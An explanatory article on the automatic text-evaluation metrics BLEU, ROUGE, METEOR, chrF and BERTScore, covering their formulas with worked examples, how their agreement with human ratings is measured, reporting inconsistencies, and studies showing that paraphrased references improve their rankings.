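# BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore with high-quality references: agreement with human judgement and known weaknesses

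## What reference-based metrics are for and how they are tested

BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore are automatic metrics for machine-written text. Each compares a candidate (the text being assessed) with a reference (a text that researchers accept as a good answer to the same task) and returns a score for how similar they are. Researchers use that score as a stand-in for human judgement of translations, summaries and, more controversially, dialogue and other writing. The metrics have had a poor reputation in this role for most of their history. A low score can mean that the candidate is bad, but it can also mean that the reference is bad or is only one of many good answers. Much of the argument over the metrics is about how often each of these happens.

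Reference-based metrics are useful because people judge text well, but slowly and at a cost. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) complained that a human evaluation of translation systems could take weeks or months and that the labour could not be reused on the next version, while developers wanted to check the effect of changes they made daily. BLEU assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", as the metric was meant to stand in for skilled judges when evaluations had to be quick or frequent. Once someone has written the references, another run costs almost nothing. Human ratings are still expensive, and Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, add that existing collections of these ratings are mostly in English and need renewal as systems change.

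### The families of metrics

BLEU is an overlap metric that counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the candidate shares with one or more references. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) does something similar for summaries, counting the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a machine summary shares with human-written ones. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed *METEOR* to fix what they saw as weaknesses in BLEU. It matches individual words, and accepts synonyms and other grammatical forms as well as exact matches.

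An embedding metric compares words by their vectors instead of requiring exact matches. A language model assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that depends on context, so "film" in one text and "movie" in the other can count as a near match. The best-known embedding metric is BERTScore, which appeared in 2020 and is named after the BERT language model.

Trained metrics such as COMET and BLEURT are models fitted to human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new text. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a text or choose between two, with or without a reference. Eigler and colleagues say that trained metrics correlate best with human judgement, and warn that using one LLM to grade another's output can be circular.

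All four of the older metrics came with evidence that they agreed with human judgement, but they were tested in different ways. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) compares the original tests. Lin tested ROUGE on summaries from the Document Understanding Conference of 2001 to 2003 and measured agreement for whole systems. BERTScore was tested on translation, image captions and paraphrases, and for single outputs as well as whole systems. The tests also used different correlation measures, and Oliva and colleagues conclude that the results don't show which metric would do better under another's conditions.

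### How much researchers still use them

Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026) recalls that by 2010 the field expected translation papers to use BLEU and summarisation papers to use ROUGE, and that human evaluation had become unusual at the main conferences. The yearly WMT translation contest continued to use human evaluation. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 by hand and found that a growing number drew their conclusions from BLEU alone.

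For summarisation, *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. The shares among papers that evaluated summaries are slightly higher, because the survey included some papers that evaluated none.

For a newer and much larger count, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, checked samples by hand, and kept 3,334 papers on the most common text-generation tasks. BLEU's share of translation papers fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when COMET's share was 39.0%. ROUGE and BERTScore still lead in summarisation. BLEU is also the most frequent automatic metric for dialogue, a task very different from the translation it was designed for. There was a larger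 change in the use of LLM judges, which rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

*Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) reports that 98.8% of translation papers from 2020 to 2023 (341 of 345) used BLEU, while only 10.4% used COMET. Such counts depend a good deal on how the papers were selected, and "BLEU" was one of the search terms used to find these.

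Overlap metrics persist because they are fast, need little computing power, and return the same score every time. Most datasets also come with a single reference, which encourages researchers to compare outputs against it. Researchers also use these metrics out of habit. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that only about one in nine mentions of BLEU or ROUGE came with a statement of which quality (such as fluency or relevance) the metric was supposed to measure.

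Reiter makes a more basic objection to reference-based evaluation, arguing that if machine text can be better than human text, it makes no sense to score it by its closeness to a human text. The premise has some support. When three raters scored summaries blind for Casola and colleagues, they typically rated the LLM summaries higher than the human ones. But the objection applies to references of ordinary human quality, and it is much weaker if the reference is better than the candidate.

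### Measuring agreement with people

Metrics of every family are tested the same way. Researchers collect outputs from several systems, ask people to rate them, run the metric on the same outputs, and compute how closely the two sets of scores agree. LLM judges need this test as much as BLEU does, but researchers often skip it. Yang and colleagues found 679 papers that used an LLM judge, of which 254 compared its verdicts with those of people.

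The oldest measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. With x for the metric's scores, y for the human ratings, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Pearson's correlation coefficient equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Because the formula uses the sizes of the differences between scores, one system far from the rest can dominate the result.

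Kendall's tau uses only the order. Take every possible pair of items, count the pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs. Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the metric yields A, C, B, D. Four systems make six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD), and the two rankings differ only on BC, so

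tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores, is 0.80 for the same two rankings. Figures from papers that use different correlation measures therefore can't be compared directly.

The agreement rate is the simplest of the lot: the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the item that people prefer. In the example it is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would get 50%. Where there are no ties, tau follows directly from it. If a is the share of pairs ordered alike, then 1 − a is the share ordered differently, and

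tau = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

An agreement rate of 74% is thus a tau of about 0.48. Both numbers describe the same performance, although the first sounds respectable and the second mediocre. The conversion fails when there are ties, which are common when people rate on a five-point scale, and papers use different rules to handle them.

Tests also differ in what they count as an item. At the system level, each system gets one overall metric score and one overall human score, and the test checks whether the metric ranks the systems in the same order as people do. At the segment level, the items are single outputs, typically one translated sentence or one summary. Agreement is much harder to achieve at the segment level, and Papineni and colleagues explained why. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia", but over a large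 test set such accidents should affect all systems about equally and cancel out. They claimed agreement with human judgement only for averages over a whole test set.

The METEOR tests show that a metric can agree with human judges much more closely on whole systems than on individual sentences. Banerjee and Lavie used seven systems' English translations of 920 Chinese sentences, each rated by two judges for adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and fluency. At the system level, METEOR had a Pearson correlation of 0.964 with the human scores, against 0.817 for BLEU. When they computed METEOR's correlation over the individual sentences of each system and averaged the results, it was 0.331.

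So a metric can be nearly perfect at ranking systems but weak at picking the better of two sentences, and its system-level correlation is no guide to how well it does the latter. That correlation is also less precise than its three decimal places imply. With only seven systems, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.817 runs from about 0.17 to 0.97.

### Close systems and noisy ratings

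The same metric also correlates better with human ratings when the systems differ widely in quality than when they are nearly equal. Suppose a metric's score is a system's true quality plus a random error, where quality has standard deviation s across the systems and the error has standard deviation e. The correlation between score and quality is then s / √(s² + e²). With e fixed, this is 0.95 when s is three times e, 0.71 when s equals e, and 0.45 when s is half of e. Errors in the human ratings lower the correlation further, so even a metric that tracked true quality perfectly would have a correlation below 1.

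Papineni and colleagues first tested BLEU on translations from Chinese by three machine systems and two human translators. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese rated the translations, and BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. But the machine systems had BLEU scores of 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093, and the humans 0.193 and 0.257, so the machines, which are what a developer would want to compare, took up only about a fifth of the range. BLEU ranked the three machines correctly, though three systems are very few to go on.

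According to Oliva and colleagues, Mathur and others found in 2020 that translation metrics correlated less strongly with human judgement among the top systems and among systems of similar quality. Oliva and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Novikova and others, which found that overlap metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to tell middling outputs from good ones.

The range is narrower still with current models. Casola and colleagues had raters score summaries by four LLMs, whose averages ranged from 4.68 to 4.82 out of 5 for fluency and from 4.42 to 4.75 for coherence. The metrics correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings, but did better on news summaries by systems from 2017 to 2019. The comparison is imperfect because the newer set covers twelve genres and had different raters, but the formula predicts lower correlation when nearly all the summaries are good.

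Human judges vary in leniency, and they disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. In the BLEU test, the English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, found one human translator better than the other. The Chinese speakers found no clear difference, perhaps because they paid more attention to meaning than to fluency. Expertise also matters. Oliva and colleagues cite a comparison on weather forecasts in which most metrics agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Reiter adds a more recent problem: paid online raters may use a chatbot to do the rating.

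Banerjee and Lavie roughly measured part of this noise by repeating their sentence-level test with ratings that another group had normalised to reduce the differences between judges. METEOR's correlation rose from 0.331 to 0.365 on the Chinese data and from 0.347 to 0.403 on a similar Arabic set, with no change to the metric or the references.

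## How the scores are computed and what the formulas cannot see

Anyone can work out most of these metrics by hand on a short text. Take an invented sentence about a medical trial and two attempts to say the same thing, all in lower case and without punctuation:

- Reference 1: "the medicine does not reduce the risk of stroke in adults"
- Candidate A: "the medicine does reduce the risk of stroke in adults"
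- Candidate B: "adults who take the drug are no less likely to have a stroke"

Candidate A leaves out "not", which reverses the meaning and makes it wrong. Candidate B is right but shares only the words "adults", "the" and "stroke" with the reference. A person who knew the facts would prefer B, but A scores much higher on BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR.

### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Repetition can inflate a plain count. Google Cloud's documentation page *The BLEU translation quality metric* gives the candidate "the the the cat mat" for the reference "the cat is on the mat". All five words occur in the reference, so plain precision would be 5/5. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a word is counted no more often than it occurs in the reference. The third "the" is not counted, and precision falls to 4/5.

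BLEU does this for runs of one, two, three and four words:

pₙ = clipped matches of length n / all n-grams of length n in the candidate

Candidate A has p₁ = 10/10, p₂ = 8/9, p₃ = 6/8 and p₄ = 4/7. With "not" gone, "does" stands next to "reduce", and that join spoils one run of two words, two runs of three and three runs of four. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

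BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. For A, the geometric mean is 0.786 and the penalty is e^(1 − 11/10) = 0.905, so BLEU is 0.71. Many papers multiply the score by 100, which would give 71.

Candidate B matches 3 of its 13 single words but no run of two or more. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so B's BLEU is 0. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, accepted that a translation sharing no words with the references scores 0 however fluent it is, but B scores 0 even though it shares words with its reference. The cut-off is also abrupt. In another of Google Cloud's examples, two translations of a sentence about a Mars rover match 8 and 9 of their 11 tokens (words or punctuation marks). Their BLEU scores are 0 and 0.27, because only the second has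 a matching run of four.

As originally defined, BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, which avoids most such zeros. Software that scores single sentences usually applies smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small number. One common scheme uses 1/2 for the first zero, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third, which gives B a score of 0.04.

BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead of recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. It needs some check on length because a candidate consisting only of the words "the medicine" could have perfect precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain that recall is unsuitable because BLEU can take several references at once, and different translators choose different words for the same thing. A good translation uses one of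 those words, but using all of them would raise recall. BLEU therefore checks only that the candidate is long enough. It has no separate penalty for long candidates because surplus words already lower precision.

With several references, BLEU clips each n-gram's count at its highest count in any single reference, and r is the reference length closest to the candidate's. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, a 12-word candidate gets no brevity penalty. BLEU adds up the lengths over the whole test set before computing the penalty, so longer candidates can offset a few short ones.

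Papineni and colleagues also varied the length of the n-grams on translations from French and Spanish. Short n-grams correlated better with adequacy ratings, and long ones with fluency ratings. Single words seemed to be the best predictor of adequacy. This fits the formula's intended design, which uses word choice as a proxy for meaning and longer word sequences as a proxy for grammar.

### ROUGE

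In *ROUGE*, Lin put recall where BLEU has precision:

ROUGE-N = matched n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Candidate A has a ROUGE-1 recall of 10/11 and B of 3/11. Recall suits summaries, where a main concern is whether the important content is there, but it has the opposite weakness to precision: a candidate can raise it by simply going on for longer. Lin's test data limited this, because the summaries had set lengths, such as about 10, 50 or 100 words. Researchers now often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

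F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

By this measure A scores 0.95 and B 0.25.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A, it is all ten words. For B, it is only "the" and "stroke", because "adults" comes first in B and last in the reference. The F1 scores are 0.95 for A and 0.17 for B.

Lin's example shows what the subsequence adds. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-2 scores them equally because each shares only one pair of adjacent words with the reference, "the gunman". ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. But it also gives 0.5 to a third candidate, "the gunman police killed", because it counts either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both. Lin also proposed ROUGE-S, which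 counts every pair of words that appears in the same order as in the reference, regardless of any words between them. It gives the three candidates 0.5, 0.17 and 0.33.

When there were several references, Lin scored the candidate against each one and took the highest score. His software repeated this with each reference left out in turn and averaged the results, so that human summaries, which can be scored only against the others, would be on the same scale. According to *References Matter*, users of ROUGE today take either the maximum or the mean of the scores.

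### METEOR and chrF

Banerjee and Lavie objected that BLEU counts n-grams without deciding which word in the candidate corresponds to which word in the reference. METEOR first builds an alignment, in which each word has at most one partner in the other text. It matches identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Each stage considers only words that are still unmatched. If several alignments have the same number of matches, METEOR uses the one with the fewest crossings when the two texts are written one above the other and lines join the matched words.

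The alignment yields a precision P and a recall R for single words, and METEOR combines them with most of the weight on recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Their evidence for this weighting came from the seven Chinese–English systems described above. Single-word recall alone had a system-level correlation of 0.941 with human scores, compared with 0.752 for precision.

A penalty for broken order comes last. METEOR groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where the words of a chunk are adjacent and in the same order in both texts:

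Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

Candidate A has ten matched words in two chunks, one on each side of the missing "not". Its Fmean is 0.917 and its penalty is 0.004, which gives a METEOR score of 0.91. Candidate B has an Fmean of 0.268, but its three matched words are in three chunks, so it receives the maximum penalty of 0.5 and its score falls to 0.13. These figures use exact matches only. A synonym list that paired "drug" with "medicine" could raise B's score to 0.28 at most, because synonym lists don't match "no less likely" with "does not reduce the risk".

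chrF, which Popović introduced in 2015, compares runs of characters instead of words. In its usual form it averages precision and recall over runs of one to six characters and gives recall more weight. "Reduces" and "reduced" then get partial credit for the letters they share, with no need for a stemmer or a dictionary. This is helpful in languages whose words have many endings. Candidate A still loses very little, since "not" is only three letters.

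### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) also starts from the problem of paraphrase. In its example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore runs candidate and reference separately through a language model to get a vector for each token. (The tokens here are words or pieces of words.) The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors: 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a two-word candidate and a three-word reference have these invented similarities:

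| | Reference word 1 | Reference word 2 | Reference word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate word 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Candidate word 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

BERTScore matches each word to the most similar word in the other text, which is called greedy matching. Precision is the average of the highest values in each row, (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Recall is the average of the highest values in each column, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.77. The F1 is 0.81. Unlike METEOR, BERTScore can match the same word twice. Here, reference words 2 and 3 both match candidate word 2.

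Real scores crowd into a narrow band near the top of the scale, which makes them hard to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They paired a million random sentences with other random sentences, averaged the BERTScore of these unrelated pairs to get a baseline b, and stretched the scale so that b becomes 0:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

If b were 0.6, the F1 of 0.81 in the example would become 0.52. Rescaling does not change the ranking of systems or the correlation with human ratings.

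The vectors let BERTScore recognise B as a paraphrase, but they do much less to penalise A for omitting "not". All ten of A's words also appear in the reference, so if the omission hardly changed their vectors, only "not" would lack a good match. Even if the best match for "not" had a similarity of just 0.5, recall would be 10.5/11 and F1 0.98. In practice, the omission also shifts the vectors of the surrounding words, which lowers the score somewhat further, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally.

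### What a second reference changes

The table gives the scores before and after adding a second correct reference, "adults who take the drug are just as likely to have a stroke", which is worded more like B. BLEU is computed without smoothing, METEOR counts only exact matches, and ROUGE and METEOR use whichever reference gives the higher score.

| Metric | A, reference 1 | B, reference 1 | A, both references | B, both references |
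|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| METEOR | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The correct candidate recovers nearly all the ground it had lost. The wrong one loses nothing and stays ahead on every line.

This pattern holds beyond the example. Adding a reference can give a candidate more matches but never remove them, because BLEU clips each count at the highest in any one reference and the other metrics keep the best score across references. BLEU can fall only through its length term, when the new reference is longer than the candidate and closer to it in length than the existing references are. Adding a better reference is therefore more likely to correct a score that is too low than one that is too high.

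There are two ways around this, but neither is satisfactory. One is to average over the references instead of taking the maximum. A's ROUGE-1 then drops to 0.61, still above B's 0.55, but a candidate identical to reference 1 would get only 0.63. A therefore loses points mainly for its wording and very few for its error. The other is to keep only reference 2. BLEU then puts the candidates in the right order, with 0.67 for B and 0 for A, but reference 1, a correct sentence, would also score 0. The order improves because B's wording is closer to reference 2, and a wrong candidate with that wording would benefit just as much.

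If B instead read "adults who take the drug are far less likely to have a stroke", it would be false, but its BLEU score would still be exactly 0.67 because neither "no less" nor "far less" matches either reference.

Computing more metrics of the same kind would not expose the problem. Overlap scores come from the same matching words, so five that all put A above B are not five independent pieces of evidence. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) cites a 2022 survey by Zhou and others in which researchers described pressure towards a "kitchen sink" approach to evaluation.

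### Weights, order and length

Overlap metrics in their basic form treat all words alike. In the medicine example, candidate A dropped "not", which reversed the meaning. Suppose it had dropped the second "the" instead, giving "the medicine does not reduce risk of stroke in adults". That sentence is correct and arguably better English than the reference, yet it gets the same scores as the version with the opposite meaning, with a BLEU of 0.71, a ROUGE-1 of 0.95 and a METEOR of 0.91. Google Cloud similarly warns its users that dropping "a" lowers the score as much as writing "ESA" for "NASA".

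Weighting the words is an obvious remedy, and some metrics try it. METEOR 1.5, a version from 2014, weighs content words and function words differently. BERTScore has an option that weights each token by its inverse document frequency (idf):

idf(w) = −log(share of reference sentences that contain w)

A word found in one reference sentence out of a thousand gets a weight of 6.9, and a word found in one out of ten gets 2.3. This weighting helps with names and technical terms but not with negation, because it further reduces the weight of common words such as "not".

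Word order is the subject of a well-known argument by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. BLEU rewards matching runs of words but does not check where in the sentence they stand. So one can cut a candidate at every point where two neighbouring words do not form a matching pair, shuffle the pieces, and lose no matches. If the candidate has k words and b matching pairs, the number of pieces is k − b, and the number of orderings is at least

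(k − b)!

where "!" means the product of all whole numbers up to that one. Their example is an 18-word translation with 10 matching pairs, which leaves 8 pieces and 8! = 40,320 orderings. For some sentences in a real system's output the number exceeded 10⁷³.

With both references, candidate B breaks into four pieces: "adults who take the drug are", "no", "less" and "likely to have a stroke". All 24 orderings of these pieces have a BLEU score of 0.67, including "likely to have a stroke less no adults who take the drug are".

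The same paper adds that swapping an unmatched word for any other unmatched word leaves the BLEU score unchanged. In its example, "when" and "taken" could be replaced with "black" and "helicopters". With several references, a candidate can also combine matching fragments from different references into nonsense and still get credit for the matches. The paper concludes that people would not rate all these variants equally, so a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

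This argument is hard to dispute logically, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether real systems produce the bad variants. Modern systems rarely scramble a sentence, and Callison-Burch and colleagues themselves observe that the number of orderings shrinks as translations come closer to the references. The part of the argument about unmatched words is more relevant today, because a fluent system can easily write "far less" instead of "no less".

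They also found the problem in real output from a 2005 evaluation. Two systems translated an Arabic sentence about an Iranian minister's boycott of a conference. One left out the boycott, and the other wrote that the minister "will not attend". The first translation shared 27 single words, 20 two-word sequences, 15 three-word sequences and 10 four-word sequences with the reference translations, and the second shared 24, 19, 15 and 12. The counts are close, but two judges gave the first translation 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy and the second 5 and 4.

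The metrics differ widely in how they treat word order. Zhang and colleagues remark that BLEU only mildly penalises "B because A" in place of "A because B" when the clauses are long. Suppose such a sentence has 20 different words, ten before "because" and nine after. Swapping the clauses reverses cause and effect, but ROUGE-1 is still 1.00 and BLEU is 0.87. METEOR has an explicit penalty for word order, yet it scores 0.998 because three chunks among 20 words incur almost no penalty. ROUGE-L drops to 0.50 because it can count only one of the two clauses.

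Length affects the scores even when every word is right. The brevity penalty cuts BLEU to 37% of its value when a candidate is half as long as the reference, whether the missing half was essential or padding. Very long references also make BLEU less reliable. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scored chatbot answers against references from various language models. The more the references differed from the answers in length, the less often BLEU agreed with people about which answer was better (correlation −0.78).

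Their explanation is that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful ones. BLEU's brevity penalty probably contributes too. One model's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers. At that ratio, an answer 10% longer than another has a brevity factor 50% higher, so the comparison depends largely on length. At a ratio of 1.6, typical of the references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the factor is 16% higher. An excellent answer can therefore be a poor reference for BLEU because it is too long.

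### One name, several computations

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) showed that "BLEU" in practice covers a family of computations. The score depends on the number of references, the maximum n-gram length, the smoothing, the treatment of capitals and, above all, tokenisation. Tokenisation splits a text into the units to count and determines, for example, whether "rich-text" is one word or two.

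Post scored one system's translations in twelve language directions, using three common ways of splitting the text. Scores for the same translations differed by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the 100-point scale, and by about 1.0 on average. Ignoring capitalization raised scores by as much as 1.3 points. Post also imitated a plausible mistake, replacing rare words with a placeholder in the references as well as in the output, which raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. These differences are larger than many of the improvements papers reported at the time.

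The number of references matters at least as much for anyone comparing published scores. For English to Finnish, the same system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Test sets with four references produced scores in the high 40s, which readers could easily mistake for a sign that those languages were easier to translate.

Adding a reference can raise a system's BLEU score without any change to its translations, which makes general guides to BLEU scores hard to trust. In Google Cloud's rough guideline, for example, a score of 20 to 29 means that the gist is clear despite serious grammatical errors, and 40 to 50 means high quality.

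Readers often couldn't correct for such differences because papers did not describe their settings. Post examined seven influential papers and could not establish the exact configuration for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The test data could also differ, because two versions of the popular 2014 English–German set were in circulation, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

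The effects can be much larger on unusual text, such as glosses, which are written labels for signs in a sign language and often contain digits and symbols. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example in which one pair of gloss sequences scores 25.61 with the usual tokeniser and 10.18 with none. The tokeniser raises the score by splitting off asterisks as separate words, which then match each other. Even the lower score would be zero without smoothing, because the two sequences have no run of three glosses in common.

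*Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) found that some papers on generating code comments averaged BLEU over single sentences, while others computed it once for the whole test set, with or without smoothing. In one example, splitting the text differently changed the score by more than 15 points under one BLEU variant and by nearly 40 under another.

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes untokenised text, tokenises it, and downloads the standard test sets so that users never handle the references. It also prints a line recording every setting, which authors can copy into their papers. Translation researchers have largely adopted it, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls it the gold standard for published scores. Other versions of BLEU are still used elsewhere. *TensorBLEU* itself presents a fast implementation for scoring single sentences during model training. Chang and colleagues ran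 their experiments with a smoothed version from the Hugging Face library, then recommended SacreBLEU for its speed.

ROUGE has had a more serious problem, because some of the software computed it incorrectly. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed over 2,000 papers that used the metric. According to the summary in *Meh-Tricks*, a student project at the University of Göttingen, most of these papers left out settings needed to reproduce their scores, and differences in procedure were common and changed the results. The summary adds that thousands of papers used non-standard packages whose defects produced provably incorrect scores. *Meh-Tricks* applies the same kind of audit to METEOR.

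Removing stop words, which are very common words, before computing ROUGE can greatly affect the score. Lin tested the metric on the original words, on stemmed words, and on texts without stop words. Lists of stop words often include "not". With such a list, candidate A and reference 1 both become "medicine reduce risk stroke adults", and the wrong answer gets a perfect score.

BERTScore has even more settings, because its scores depend on the language model and the layer that supplies the vectors. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve models and chose the layer of each that performed best on translation data from 2016. They used a 24-layer model called RoBERTa-large for English, a Chinese version of BERT for Chinese, and a multilingual version for other languages.

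The choice between precision, recall and F1 can matter too. On translations from German, all the variants tested in the BERTScore paper had system-level correlations with human scores between 0.997 and 0.999. On translations from Turkish, the correlation was 0.05 for recall, 0.50 for F1, 0.79 for precision and 0.83 for F1 with idf weights. The Turkish test had only five systems, so a single one could swing the result, and these figures are poor grounds for preferring one variant in general. Since the results can vary this much, a paper should state which variant it used, along with the model, the layer and any weighting or rescaling.

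## Experiments that change only the human reference

Researchers can test the effect of the reference separately from choices about the metric, such as the tokeniser, smoothing or model layer. They keep the translations, human ratings and metric fixed, swap in another reference, and see whether the scores agree better or worse with the ratings. Most of the recent interest in such tests goes back to *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020). The paper covers 22 systems that translated news from English to German for the 2019 WMT contest.

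They suspected that the usual references suffer from translationese. Human translators tend to work phrase by phrase, so their translations often follow the word order of the source and are influenced by its wording. Translations also tend to be simpler than text originally written in the language. A machine translation with the same traits will share more n-grams with such a reference than one in more natural German, even if the more natural translation is better.

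### Paraphrasing as much as possible

Freitag and colleagues commissioned two kinds of new reference. Ten professional linguists translated the 1,997 test sentences again, without dictionaries or machine translation, in a tool that blocked copying and pasting. Other linguists then paraphrased both the original reference and the new one. In a trial on 100 sentences, the paraphrasers changed very little, so the final instructions were to paraphrase "as much as possible". They were to note the key concepts in a sentence, write their own version without looking at the sentence, and then change whatever still resembled it.

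One of the sentences was the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation follows the English order. One of the paraphrases means "The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent".

Raters also scored each set of references for adequacy, from 0 to 100. The researchers then assembled three more sets by taking the best-rated version of each sentence. The last column shows how well BLEU ranked the 22 systems with each set.

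| Reference | Adequacy | BLEU's tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better of the two translations | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Better of the two paraphrases | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Best of all four | 95.3 | 0.79 |

Twenty-two systems make 231 pairs. If there are no ties, a rise in tau from 0.72 to 0.79 means that BLEU put about 24 pairs in the wrong order instead of 32. A second ordinary translation achieved more than half of this modest gain without any paraphrasing. Paraphrasing that translation added only 0.01 to tau, or about one pair.

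The 2018 contest gave a much clearer result. With a paraphrased reference, BLEU's tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91, an increase in agreement rate from about 88% to 96%. METEOR rose from 0.75 to 0.84 and BERTScore from 0.80 to 0.90. In 2019, the paraphrase of the original also helped METEOR (0.74 to 0.81), BERTScore (0.78 to 0.82) and chrF (0.74 to 0.78). It did not help TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference.

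The best systems are harder to rank because they are closer in quality. With the original reference, the seven systems that people rated highest in 2019 had BLEU scores between 42.4 and 46.0, and the one people liked best, from Facebook, came sixth. BLEU ordered 12 of the 21 pairs of systems correctly and 8 wrongly, and one pair tied. With the paraphrased reference, the scores fell to between 13.3 and 15.1, but BLEU ordered 19 pairs correctly and the other two tied. One of those ties was between systems with nearly equal human scores, 0.214 and 0.213.

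So a BLEU score of 15 can be more informative than one of 44. The linguists deliberately avoided the obvious wording, which lowered every system's score.

### Three systems in the wrong order

The same paper includes a more targeted test, on three systems where the researchers expected BLEU to fail. The first was trained only on parallel text, meaning English sentences paired with German translations. The second added automatic post-editing, in which another model rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third used back-translation, in which a model translates text originally written in German into English, and the main system learns to produce the original German from that English. Post-editing and back-translation both expose the system to German that is not a translation.

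| | Parallel text only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adequacy rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first with the original reference but put all three systems in the right order with the paraphrase. The margins were only 0.2 points, however, and a random ordering of three systems is right one time in six. The better-rated paraphrases gave the same order (12.4, 12.8 and 13.0). Every reference set that contained ordinary translations got the order wrong, including the one with an adequacy rating of 95.3. Freitag and colleagues ask whether lower BLEU scores had led researchers to discard techniques that improved translation.

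The matching n-grams show where the points came from. In the Facebook system's output, the four-token sequences that most often matched the original reference were pieces of reported speech (punctuation marks count as tokens). The German for ", he said." matched 28 times, and the German for "added that", with its comma, matched 8 times. Such matches mostly reward a translation for putting "he said" where the English has it. With the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were "Wheeling, West Virginia", "from Christine Blasey Ford" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which carry news content, but each matched only three times. Matches with a paraphrase are more meaningful but rarer, so a small test set may contain too few of them.

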